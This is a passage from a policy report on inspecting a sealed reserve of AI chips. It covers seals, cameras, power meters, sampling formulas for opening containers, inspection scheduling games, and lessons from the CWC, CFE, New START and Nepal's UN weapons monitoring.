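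Limiting the supply is better still. If the cable and fuses can deliver only 50 kilowatts, nobody can run even one of these racks at full load on grid power. Someone could still run three of the smaller servers on the spare 30 kilowatts, so the meter remains useful. The meter won't detect power from other sources, such as a generator or a cable that inspectors don't know about.

Heat sensors can help fill that gap. Whatever the power source, chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so one rack warms a building as much as 60 two-kilowatt fan heaters would. Thermometers inside the store would register this quickly, and infrared images taken from outside could reveal a large installation. Wasil and colleagues consider the heat from computing hardware hard to mask, though they note that a host might hide it by pumping it into a large body of water. A small load on a hot day could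 also escape notice, and sensors in the store are no help once the chips have left.

All this equipment has to last as long as the reserve. The IAEA's register of safeguards equipment lists about 55,600 items, which cost more than €259 million. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its present equipment will cost more than members have contributed for replacements in the past. A chip reserve would need far fewer devices, but its parties should agree at the start who will pay to replace them.

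### Two layers that fail for different reasons

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the seals on a reserve miss 10 per cent of secret openings and that better seals might cut this to 5 per cent. If the inspectorate instead keeps the old seals and adds a camera that misses 20 per cent, only 2 per cent of openings will escape both (10 per cent of 20 per cent). Adding the camera therefore helps more than buying better seals, even though the camera alone misses more openings than either type of seal. This calculation is valid only if the seals and the camera fail independently.

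A shared cause of failure can remove the advantage. Let *p* be the chance that the seal misses an opening, *q* the chance that the camera does, and *c* the chance that one event disables both. The chance that the host escapes detection is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *q*

If *c* is 5 per cent, the result is 6.9 per cent instead of 2 per cent, which makes the old seal and the camera together worse than the better seal alone.

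A power cut is the most obvious way for several devices to fail at once. Cameras, laser curtains and electronic seals all stop working if the cut outlasts their batteries, and the remote link may fail much sooner. The host controls the building's electricity and could choose when to cut it. Passive seals, which include metal seals and some fibre-optic seals, need no power and keep working. Pairing a camera with a passive seal is therefore safer than pairing it with an electronic one, even though the electronic seal records more.

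Other shared causes of failure are easier to miss. Two seals of the same model may have the same flaw. A camera and an electronic seal may send their data through one cable, or one technician may maintain both. A fire or flood can destroy every layer at once. The inspectorate can vary its suppliers, separate the data links and send different people to check different devices, but it can't remove every shared cause.

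The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025, where availability is one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of uses. This average does not show whether failures occurred together, or how the equipment would perform if the host wanted it to fail.

Nuclear inspectors combine methods in practice. In the same year, the IAEA approved a dual containment and surveillance system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities, remote data and equipment in the field helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge. Georgia Tech says of nuclear inspections generally that no single tool gives the full picture, and that losing one weakens the whole system over time.

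Losing the monitoring record can leave a permanent gap in what inspectors know. After Iran removed monitoring equipment in 2022, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and stocks. Chip inspectors could at least count the reserve again. A recount could not show whether anyone had used the chips during the gap, but intact passive seals could.

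### Location checks inside the chip

In a location check, a distant server sends a message to a powered chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the message left puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers may narrow the location to a country or region, but are unlikely to identify a particular warehouse.

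Sealed chips are powered off, so they can't reply to location checks. Inspectors could power them up during a visit, but they would already know where the chips were. A missing reply doesn't show that a chip is still in its container, because a diverted chip in a hidden data centre with no outside connection wouldn't reply either. Location checks could be useful only if a chip outside the reserve answered with an identity from the sealed list, which would show that somebody had either removed the chip or copied its key.

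These checks have little legal basis. The American legislation that Jacobs described appears not to have taken effect by October 2026. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed location tracking among the methods that may need more research, and noted that the real-world effectiveness of some of these methods was still unknown. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still treated tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip as something to develop, and relied on physical access by inspectors until it was ready. A rule that covered only newly sold chips would also miss any already in the reserve.

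## Deciding how often to visit and how many containers to open

Seals and cameras can both fail, so inspectors also need to open some containers. They can't open all 1,000 at every visit, because that would mean breaking every seal and repeating the baseline count, so they open a sample. The sample size depends on how large a diversion they want to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

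### Quantity, time and probability

The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around the same three numbers. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. It ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a diversion of a given size. When inspectors check a random sample, the agency usually aims for 20, 50 or 90 per cent.

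The 2001 edition, since superseded, shows how the IAEA once turned these numbers into a timetable. The agency aimed to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for material that needed further enrichment or irradiation. Detection times were supposed to roughly match conversion times, but the agency accepted a one-month goal for metal that a state could convert in 7 to 10 days. In the early 2000s it began to draw up separate plans for individual states, but a target can still be a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a set period.

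No agreement has set these numbers for AI chips, so applying them to a sealed reserve is an inference.

### How many chips matter

A few chips can do the same work as many if they run for longer, whereas a bomb needs a certain mass of plutonium however long the state is willing to wait. The quantity of chips worth detecting therefore depends on what the agreement forbids and on how long the host could run them before anyone noticed.

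Proposed limits on AI training are usually stated in operations, the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Existing law sets higher thresholds with milder consequences. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶.

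An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a reasonable assumption is that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10²⁴ operations would take one H100 about 29,000 days, or 965 H100s 30 days. The table is based on the assumptions that each container holds 72 chips, each equal to one H100, and that the host runs them for 30 days.

| What the agreement forbids | H100s the host needs | Containers it must empty | Openings for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
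|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeping more than 16 H100s in one unmonitored place | 17 | 1 | 950 |
| A run of 10²² operations | 10 | 1 | 950 |
| A run of 10²⁴ operations | 965 | 14 | 193 |
| A run of 10²⁵ operations | 9,646 | 134 | 23 |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 96,451 | More than the reserve holds | n/a |

The same reserve could thus need 23 openings or 950, depending on the rule. The host would also need fewer chips if it had longer to run them. If it could run them for a year without discovery, 80 H100s would be enough for 10²⁴ operations. It would then need to empty only two containers, and inspectors would have to open 777 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two.

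The figure would also need regular review. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable each year. If the parties lowered the limit in response, a smaller number of chips would be worth detecting, and inspectors would have to open more containers to find them.

### How many containers to open

Suppose the host has emptied *D* of the reserve's *N* containers, and inspectors open *n* containers at random. Each empty container has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *D* escape is roughly

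(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*

If the parties will accept a chance β of missing them all, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for *n*:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

The IAEA's glossary gives this formula and rounds the result up to a whole number. It is approximate because opening one container slightly changes the odds for the rest, but here any error means opening too many containers rather than too few.

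If a host empties 70 of the 1,000 containers, it removes 5,040 chips. With β at 5 per cent, the formula gives 42 openings, and an exact calculation gives 41. If the host empties only one container, inspectors have to open 950, because every container is equally likely to be in a random sample. Lower detection targets require far fewer openings. For the 70-container diversion, 33 would meet the IAEA's 90 per cent level, and 10 would meet its 50 per cent level.

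Mixing chip models in the reserve increases the number of containers inspectors need to open. The corrected ledger from the baseline count has 601 containers of model A, whose chips each count as 2.5 H100s, and 399 of model B, whose chips each count as 4. A host could remove 5,040 H100-equivalents by emptying only 28 containers of A or 18 of B. The IAEA sorts unlike items into separate groups and samples each group. Applying its formula this way gives 61 openings for A and 62 for B, or 123 in all. Inspectors who counted chips instead of computing power would open only 42 containers, which is too few. The examples below again assume that each chip equals one H100.

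A host might avoid emptying any container by taking a few chips from each. If it takes whole trays, spreading the removals this way makes them easier to discover. To obtain 5,040 chips, it has to remove 1,260 trays of four, which is enough to take at least one from every container. The first container inspectors opened would then have a gap.

A more careful host would leave the trays in place and take out the boards inside. Seven per cent of the reserve's 18,000 trays would then be missing their boards, the same share as when the host emptied 70 containers. Inspectors can look for both kinds of theft by opening 42 containers and sliding out one tray at random in each. This gives them at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft, however the host spreads the loss. Checking all 18 trays in two or three containers would involve about as many trays but would probably miss a theft of whole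 racks.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every fake they open. Detection requires them both to select a false item and to identify it as false, and the glossary defines these as separate probabilities. If the host fills the 70 containers with dummies whose labels match the declaration, inspectors who only count will still find 1,000 containers and 18,000 trays. If their test identifies half of the dummies they examine, 42 openings give a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95, and they would need about twice as many openings to get back to 95 per cent.

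More precise tests take longer, so the IAEA often divides a sample between methods, using the quickest on most items and the most precise on a few. Inspectors could similarly slide out a tray in each of the 42 containers and power up trays from only some of them. They would then have a lower chance of finding dead or weaker boards than of finding missing ones.

Checking seals is a much better way to detect small thefts than opening containers. With the 10 per cent miss rate invented earlier, checking every seal would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft of one container. Achieving the same chance by opening containers would take 900 openings. But if the host has found a way to defeat that model of seal, it can use the method on all 70 containers, and every seal will look intact. Opening containers protects against this, but it will not detect a host that can defeat the seals and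 also takes very little.

### How long a diversion takes

At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 5,040 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ operations in 5.7 days. The same number of model B chips would take less than a day and a half.

The host first has to get the chips running somewhere else. Published times for reinstalling stored AI racks are hard to find, so the following are rough estimates for 70 racks and a hidden hall that already has 8.4 megawatts of power and cooling:

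| Step | Days |
|---|---:|
| Opening the containers and loading the racks | 3 |
| Transport | 2 |
| Placing and connecting five racks a day | 14 |
| Testing and repairs | 5 |
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 6 |
| Total | 30 |

Moving and installing the racks therefore takes four times as long as the forbidden work, even without counting the year or more it might take to build a hall. But the IAEA's conversion times exclude transport and assume that a state already has every facility it needs and has tested the process with dummy components. An equally cautious chip inspectorate would assume that the hall exists and that the host has practised on other racks, which might bring the total down to two or three weeks.

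The total would be even shorter for sealed racks that the host had left in their data centre. Reconnecting them might take a few days, and the training run another six days. No practical schedule of visits could reliably catch this in time, so inspectors would have to rely on electronic seals and power meters.

Quarterly visits are too infrequent even for the warehouse. Suppose inspectors open ten containers at random each time, and the host empties 70 the day after a visit. The chance of detecting the loss is 52 per cent at the next visit, and the cumulative chance rises to 77 per cent after two visits, 89 per cent after three and 95 per cent after four. By the first of these visits, the chips would have been running for 67 days and completed about 12 times the permitted 10²⁴ operations. By the fourth, they would have completed nearly 60 times the permitted number.

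Opening 42 containers at each visit would raise the chance of detection at the first visit to 95 per cent, but that visit would still come two months after the host reached the limit. Late detection can still stop further training, and the prospect of it may deter a host that expects punishment. But it can't undo the finished run, because the host can copy the resulting model to other machines.

If the host emptied only 14 containers, it would need 30 days of computing instead of six, though it would spend less time on installation. Inspectors who opened 42 containers would then have about a 45 per cent chance of finding the theft, down from 95 per cent. A host that believed it had two months might well prefer this plan, so the inspection goal has to cover slow diversions as well as fast ones. The IAEA does this by setting one goal for an abrupt diversion and another for material that goes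 missing in small amounts over the whole accounting period.

### Fixed, random and short-notice visits

If visits fall on fixed dates, the host knows the best time to start cheating is just after one of them. Random dates remove this certainty, but only if the host can't work out when the inspectors will have used up their visits.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover. The host sees each visit, so it knows how many are left. The simplest case has two periods and one visit. The host can divert chips in one of the periods, and the inspector catches the diversion only by visiting in that period. The inspector scores 1 for catching a diversion, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The host's score is the negative of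 the inspector's.

| | Host diverts in period one | Host waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit in period one | 1: they catch the host | −1: the host diverts safely in period two |
| Inspectors save the visit | −1: they miss the diversion | 0: they visit in period two, so the host stays honest |

If inspectors always visit in period one, or always save the visit for period two, the host diverts in the other period and the inspectorate scores −1.

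Suppose instead that inspectors visit in period one with probability *p*. The inspectorate's average score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, if the host diverts at once, and −*p* if it waits. The host will choose whichever is worse for the inspectorate, so the best *p* makes them equal:

2*p* − 1 = −*p*, which gives *p* = 1/3

The inspectorate's average score is then −1/3, much better than the −1 it gets from a predictable schedule. By the same reasoning, the host should divert in period one with probability 1/3. When both play this way, the host diverts undetected four times in nine, inspectors catch it once in nine, and it does not divert four times in nine.

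Inspectors therefore save their visit two times out of three, because the prospect of a visit deters the host from cheating only until the visit is used. With one visit and more periods, they should be equally likely to visit in every period except the last, when they should be twice as likely.

For *n* periods and *m* visits with the same scores, Dresher's solution for the inspectorate's average score is

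−C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If each period is a month, roughly the estimated conversion time, one visit a year gives −0.85, four give −0.42 and eight give −0.04. With four visits, inspectors should use one in the first month with a probability of about 29 per cent.

The model assumes that inspectors can never find an earlier diversion, but an empty container in a reserve stays empty until the host refills it. The model therefore fits best when the host returns the chips before the next visit, or when discovering the diversion later is of no use. It also assumes that a visit in the same period as a diversion always detects it. Von Stengel notes that Rinderle has studied inspections that can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and that Avenhaus and Canty have studied a version where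 the speed of detection matters.

Von Stengel's extension lets the host steal several times and gain a different amount each time, as a state might by stealing nuclear material in stages until it had enough for a bomb. The inspectors' best schedule is the same however many thefts the host plans or has already completed, as long as the penalty for each theft is proportional to the gain from it. This is useful for a reserve because inspectors can't know whether they have already missed a theft.

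The inspectorate may gain by announcing the odds of a visit but not the dates. Even a diversion that inspectors catch is bad for them, because the agreement failed to prevent it. Suppose the inspectorate scores −1/2 for catching the host instead of 1, while the host's scores stay the same. If neither side can commit in advance, the inspectorate's average score in the two-period game is −2/3. If it can commit to the one-in-three schedule, the host does best to stay honest while a visit remains, and the inspectorate's average score rises to −1/3. This works only if the host believes the stated odds, so the inspectorate could draw dates by a method that the host can check afterwards.

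A random date is of limited use if the host gets long notice. The IAEA's standard agreements require at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. A host that had moved 70 racks to a hidden hall nearby might be able to bring them back within a week, but would struggle to do so in 24 hours. A host with two reserves could also borrow chips from one to fill gaps in the other. The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting several sites at once or within a short time of each other.

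The agency combines both ideas in short-notice random inspections, which it developed for plants that make nuclear fuel. Operators report what they are doing in near real time, before they know whether inspectors will come to check. The host of a chip reserve could likewise report each door opening in advance, so it couldn't invent an innocent explanation when inspectors arrived.

### Inspector-days

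Suppose a two-person team needs an hour to open a container, scan its trays, slide one out, examine the walls and fit new seals, and three minutes to check the seals on a container it doesn't open. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of two kinds of visit. In a large visit, 12 inspectors spend two days checking every seal and opening 42 containers. In a small one, four inspectors spend a day checking the seals on 100 containers and opening ten. The IAEA measures inspections in person-days, each covering up to eight hours of access for one inspector, so the large visit takes 24 person-days and the small one takes four.

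The next table gives the chance that inspectors find the 70-container diversion by opening containers before the host completes 10²⁴ operations. It assumes that the host can defeat the seals and that, if visits are on fixed dates, the host starts just after a visit. Random visits are equally likely on any day, and their number per year isn't fixed, so the host can't use past visits to predict the next one.

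| Schedule | Person-days a year | Chance of detection if the host needs 30 days | Chance if it needs 20 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 large visits on fixed dates | 96 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 large visits a year on average, at random | 96 | 27% | 19% |
| 12 small visits a year on average, at random | 48 | 40% | 29% |
| 13 small visits, one every 28 days | 52 | 52% | 0% |
| 13 large visits, one every 28 days | 312 | 96% | 0% |

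Frequent small visits do better than occasional large ones at half the cost, because timing matters more than sample size. Fixed visits every 28 days have the highest chance of success if the host needs 30 days to install the diverted chips, but they would leave only two days to react. They fail completely if the host needs only 20 days. Because installation times are so uncertain, random visits are safer, even though the best random schedule has less than a 50% chance of detecting the diversion in time.

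Twelve small visits would also fit within existing limits on nuclear inspections. The IAEA's standard agreement allows up to 50 person-days of routine inspections a year at a sealed store, excluding travel and rest. Baker roughly estimated that the direct costs of inspecting working data centres, which is harder, would be lower than or similar to those that states already accept for nuclear inspections.

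When the seals work, twelve small visits are less likely than one complete check to detect a small theft. Each visit covers the seals on only a tenth of the containers, so at the 10 per cent miss rate it has a 9 per cent chance of detecting the theft of a single container. Twelve visits raise this to 68 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for one complete check. Adding a complete check of the seals once a year would take another 12 or 13 person-days and bring the total to about 60, so the parties would need a somewhat higher limit than the one for nuclear stores.

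## Carrying out a visit, with the practice of past treaties on stored arms

Inspectors have visited stores of nerve agent, tanks, missiles and rifles that their owners had promised to leave alone, but no inspectorate appears to have visited a sealed store of chips. The agreements behind those visits settled many of the practical points that a chip inspection would raise, such as how much warning the host gets, what inspectors may open, who holds the key, and what the owner may take out for repair.

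### Chemical weapons awaiting destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to declare its stores of chemical weapons, provide an inventory, and then destroy the contents. Until then, the owner may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the inventory by counting munitions and bulk containers of each type. They may seal the parts of a store they have finished, so that nobody can move shells from there to an uncounted part. They take these seals off afterwards unless the parties agree otherwise. The convention sets no yearly quota for later visits. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice and is supposed to choose dates that the owner can't predict.

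In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stocks, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes. This success is weaker evidence than it seems that inspections of a chip reserve would work. Every declared shell eventually reached a destruction plant, where inspectors could compare what arrived with what the owner had declared. Inspectors of a chip reserve would have no such final check unless the chips were taken out again.

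### Tanks behind a fence

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, is a closer parallel to a chip reserve because it let states keep the weapons they stored. It limited how many tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces could be in active units. Article IV required the parties to put the rest in designated permanent storage sites (University of Oslo, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*).

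Under Article X, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the owner had to tell every other party where each of these sites was and how many items of each type it held. A site could contain warehouses, garages and workshops, but no firing range. It needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. Article X doesn't mention seals. These fence and gate requirements work for tanks, but a person could pass a chip over a 1.5-metre fence.

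Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors had access to equipment only as far as they needed to confirm by eye its number and its type, model or version. A team of up to nine could spend 48 hours at a site. The host received at least 36 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. The inspectors named the site between one and 16 hours after arriving, and the host then had nine hours to get them there, or 15 in difficult terrain.

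A state's inspection quota depended on how many "objects of verification" it had, meaning the units, storage sites, airfields and other places that inspectors could ask to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the quota started high so that parties could check each other's first declarations. A state with 100 objects had to accept 20 inspections in the first 120 days, ten a year during three years of reductions, 20 in the following 120 days and 15 a year after that. At that final rate, inspectors would visit an average site only once every six or seven years.

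A joint consultative group handled disagreements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with resolving disputes over verification, but the group decided by consensus, so a single objection could block a decision. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left in 2023. In March 2025, Simonet (2025) asked in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

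### Missiles with identity numbers

Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic nuclear forces twice a year, notified each other of changes in between, and sent inspectors to check the data. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes two types of inspection. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. Type Two inspections checked the data on non-deployed systems, so they are the better precedent for inspecting stored chips.

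Every missile and heavy bomber carried its own identifier. Under NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology, could never change it, and repeated it on any canister or container that held the missile. In a Type Two inspection, inspectors could read the identifier of nearly every stored missile that had been at the site when movement restrictions began. The host's escort chose where they read it from. The earlier START I treaty had required identifiers only for intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers, according to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*.

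Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the treaty's first year, each side made all 18 inspections it was allowed, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications. That is 50 notifications for each inspection. The visits checked small parts of a ledger that changed about five times a day.

On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. TASS attributes the suspension to American demands for access to Russian sites when Russia could not inspect American ones, and adds that Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. Outsiders then had to rely on estimates. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* cites a State Department assessment that Russia had not "significantly" exceeded the limits, while the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a finding that Russia may have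 slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that no binding limits remained and that nobody was negotiating new ones.

Satellites could still observe silos and submarines after inspections stopped. They can't count chips in boxes, so ending visits would weaken verification of a chip reserve much more.

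### Rifles whose owners kept the keys

Nepal's government and Maoist rebels ended a ten-year civil war in November 2006. The next month, they agreed that the United Nations would monitor some of their weapons. Under the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), available in the PA-X database of peace agreements, the Maoists would store their weapons in containers at seven camps, with an inventory by type, calibre and serial number. The UN supplied one lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander kept the key.

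The commander could therefore open a container at any time, but the opening would be noticed. A device on the door registered each opening, and a camera monitored the site 24 hours a day. Opening a container also set off a siren in both the UN's office and the commander's, unless someone had first switched it off for an inspection. UN monitors could inspect at random and without warning, with a Maoist representative present. The Nepal Army agreed to store an equal number of weapons on the same terms, and The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* confirms that an army commander kept the key to its containers.

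The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2007) counts 3,475 registered Maoist weapons. Of these, 2,855 were in containers, 524 were with camp guards and 96 were with the leaders' bodyguards, according to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*. The army then stored 2,855 of its own weapons at one barracks in Kathmandu over four days in April 2007. About 70 registration staff put a barcode on each weapon and filled 14 containers, according to RAOnline.

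That is about ten weapons per person per day. The estimate for the baseline count of the chip reserve assumed nearly 140 trays per person per day. Registering a rifle from scratch takes longer than scanning a printed label, but the gap suggests a first count of chips could take much longer than 13 working days.

The monitoring equipment arrived after the weapons. RAOnline reported that the camera, door register and sirens were working at one Maoist camp but had yet to be fitted at six others. Monitoring the containers also could not detect weapons kept elsewhere. The UN had registered 31,152 Maoist personnel, about nine for each weapon, and UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms* describes reports of unregistered weapons outside the camps, which the Maoist leaders denied.

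The monitoring continued for almost four years. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2010) records that in the last months of 2010 a joint committee considered 15 alleged violations of the wider agreement. It had resolved three, dismissed one, and was still investigating 11. The mission's mandate was due to end on 15 January 2011, and three weeks earlier the parties had no plan for who would monitor the weapons next. They reached an agreement "at the last hour", as the head of the mission put it in UN News' *Nepal* (2011). A chip agreement should name a successor to its inspectorate at the start, because seals give little assurance if nobody checks them.

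Constant presence also takes a lot of staff time. The UN had 112 arms monitors in Nepal by mid-April 2007 for eight storage areas, or 14 per area, though they also visited barracks and smaller camps. Fourteen monitors living beside one chip store would spend about 5,100 person-days there each year, compared with about 60 for the programme of random visits and one annual check of every seal.

### Who inspected whom

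In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University held a two-day research sprint on its arms control database, which covers 128 agreements. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, used the database's records of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analysed the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements rather than 33.

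Both teams find that the number of parties largely determines who inspects. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, states inspect each other under 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty inspects under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body under 21 per cent. International bodies handle only 21 of all 99 mechanisms, but nine of the 13 for challenge inspections, in which a party asks for a visit because it suspects a violation.

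A reserve agreement between the United States and China would thus have plenty of precedent for mutual inspection. The two countries could still assign challenge inspections to an outside body, since a host would have more trouble dismissing its findings as hostile. The figures don't show whether that would work better, because they count treaty provisions regardless of how often, if ever, states used them.

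Article XV of the CFE treaty, which had many parties, forbids interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance, and it also bans concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' finding that all such clauses in the data are bilateral therefore also needs checking. The dataset may leave out Article XV or classify it differently, but a multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would not be as novel as they suggest.

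They also report that international bodies use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. They recommend continuous monitoring of computing as the main layer of an AI treaty, with visits as a backstop. A sealed reserve depends more on visits because idle chips produce no network traffic and draw no power, so a distant monitor has only the seals, cameras and meters to rely on.

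### Where chips differ from weapons

The CFE and New START treaties set ceilings, so a cheat would have had too many weapons, and inspectors mainly looked for extra ones. A host that cheats on a chip reserve has too few chips in the store. This changes what inspectors can safely leave unopened, because the host might pass off empty crates as full ones to hide the missing chips. A host under a ceiling has little reason to do that.

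Chips are also much smaller and more numerous. New START limited each side to 800 launchers, and the two armies in Nepal stored 5,710 weapons between them, while the example reserve has 72,000 chips. Inspectors could read the identifying number on each stored missile, but they have to sample chips. A tray of four chips would fit in the boot of a car, so a fence can't replace a sealed container.

Old nerve agent had no ready buyers, and states paid to destroy it. By contrast, 72,000 H100s would cost $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion at the prices given earlier, and a warehouse worker could sell a single tray for more than $100,000. So when inspectors find chips missing, they can't assume that the government is responsible. The owner also loses money every month and will keep asking for permission to use or exchange the chips.

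Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely apply, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need continuous revision. The rules for a sealed store need less revision than those for a working data centre, because inspectors examine a seal in the same way whatever is behind it. The parties would mainly have to revise the conversion table, the test programs and the number of chips worth detecting.

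Two other difficulties on their list are smaller for a reserve. They point out that the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so inspectors must judge how dangerous a use is. In a sealed reserve, every use breaks the agreement, so inspectors don't have to make that judgment. They also compare inspectors' pay of $80,000 to $130,000 a year with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior machine-learning engineers may earn. A team that reads seals and scans trays needs careful technicians, and perhaps one hardware specialist for the powered tests.

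### From the announcement to the draw

The steps below are for the small visit in the inspection schedule, in which four inspectors check 100 seals and open ten of the 1,000 containers. No published proposal describes such a visit, so each step either adapts a treaty rule or is new.

The inspectorate announces the visit 24 hours before the team reaches the store, which is the shortest notice in the IAEA's standard rules for routine inspections. The CFE treaty gave 36 hours' notice but kept the destination secret until inspectors were in the country. Thirty-six hours would be too long for a host with only one reserve, because it would know the destination at once. A host with several stores could get the longer notice if inspectors named the store on arrival.

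All movement in and out of the store stops as soon as the inspectorate gives notice. New START had similar restrictions, but here arrivals matter at least as much as departures, since a host with missing racks would want to bring them back. Inspectors can check afterwards whether the host obeyed, because the cameras and the electronic seal on the building's door record the hours before their arrival. Using such records to verify the freeze appears to be new.

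The briefing follows the CFE closely. That treaty gave the host up to an hour to explain the site, its safety rules and its holdings, with a diagram. The host also had to explain any difference from its last declaration and say where absent weapons were. If more than 15 per cent were absent, inspectors could go straight to the place the host named. Fifteen per cent of the chip reserve would be 10,800 chips, so inspectors should be able to follow up any absence. The host must hand over the current ledger and a list of every door opening since the last visit before it learns which containers the team will choose. Otherwise it could wait for the choice and admit only the gaps inspectors were about to find.

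Next, one pair of inspectors examines each seal and the walls around it, as IAEA inspectors do in nuclear stores. Meanwhile, the other pair counts the containers, as in the CFE and chemical weapons stores. This pair also checks that each container's number matches its place on the diagram, a step taken from New START. A container in the wrong place may be harmless, but it could also mean that the host has been moving containers to fill a gap.

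The two sides then choose the ten containers together, which is new. New START let inspectors choose a missile themselves. The host can't predict such a choice, but the owner of valuable hardware may suspect the inspectors of choosing the racks that interest their own industry. Dice can keep the choice unpredictable without leaving it to either side. Each side rolls three ten-sided dice under a cup, and both uncover them together. They add the matching digits and keep only the last digit of each sum, so 4-7-9 and 8-5-3 give 2-2-2, or container 222. Every number from 000 to 999 is equally likely as long as at least one side's dice are fair. A program that both sides have examined can turn a longer roll into the list of 100 seals.

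A host that had emptied 70 containers with numbers ending in 7 would escape the seal check nine times out of ten if inspectors rolled one die and checked only the containers whose numbers ended in that digit. This method may seem simpler, and it also selects 100 containers and gives each a one-in-ten chance of being checked.

### From the first broken seal to the signatures

The team draws each container only when ready to open it, so the host has no time to prepare the later ones. An inspector records and removes the old seal, and the host's staff open the door. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* divided the work similarly. The escort opened a container, and inspectors looked in and measured the contents if necessary. They were finished with that container if they could confirm what was inside, and could use further procedures if they couldn't.

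Inspections of a chip store can follow this sequence but need stronger evidence, because a dummy server has the same dimensions as a real one. Inspectors scan the 18 tray labels and compare them with the ledger. The host's staff slide out one tray at random, and inspectors look for the boards and compare the glitter pattern with the first photograph of it. The staff also power up trays from a few of the ten containers, a test with no equivalent in the four precedents. Having the host's staff handle the hardware prevents arguments over who broke a board.

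The test bench and seal readers could remain at the store between visits. Under New START, inspectors could keep equipment at the point of entry in containers secured with the inspecting side's locks and seals, which neither side could open without the other present. A similar container would protect the bench from tampering by either side.

The staff replace the drying agent while the container is open. Inspectors then fit a new seal with a new number, photograph it, and take the old one away to check it for tampering. For chips, the IAEA's practice of replacing the seal is safer than putting the same lock back on the door, as was done in Nepal.

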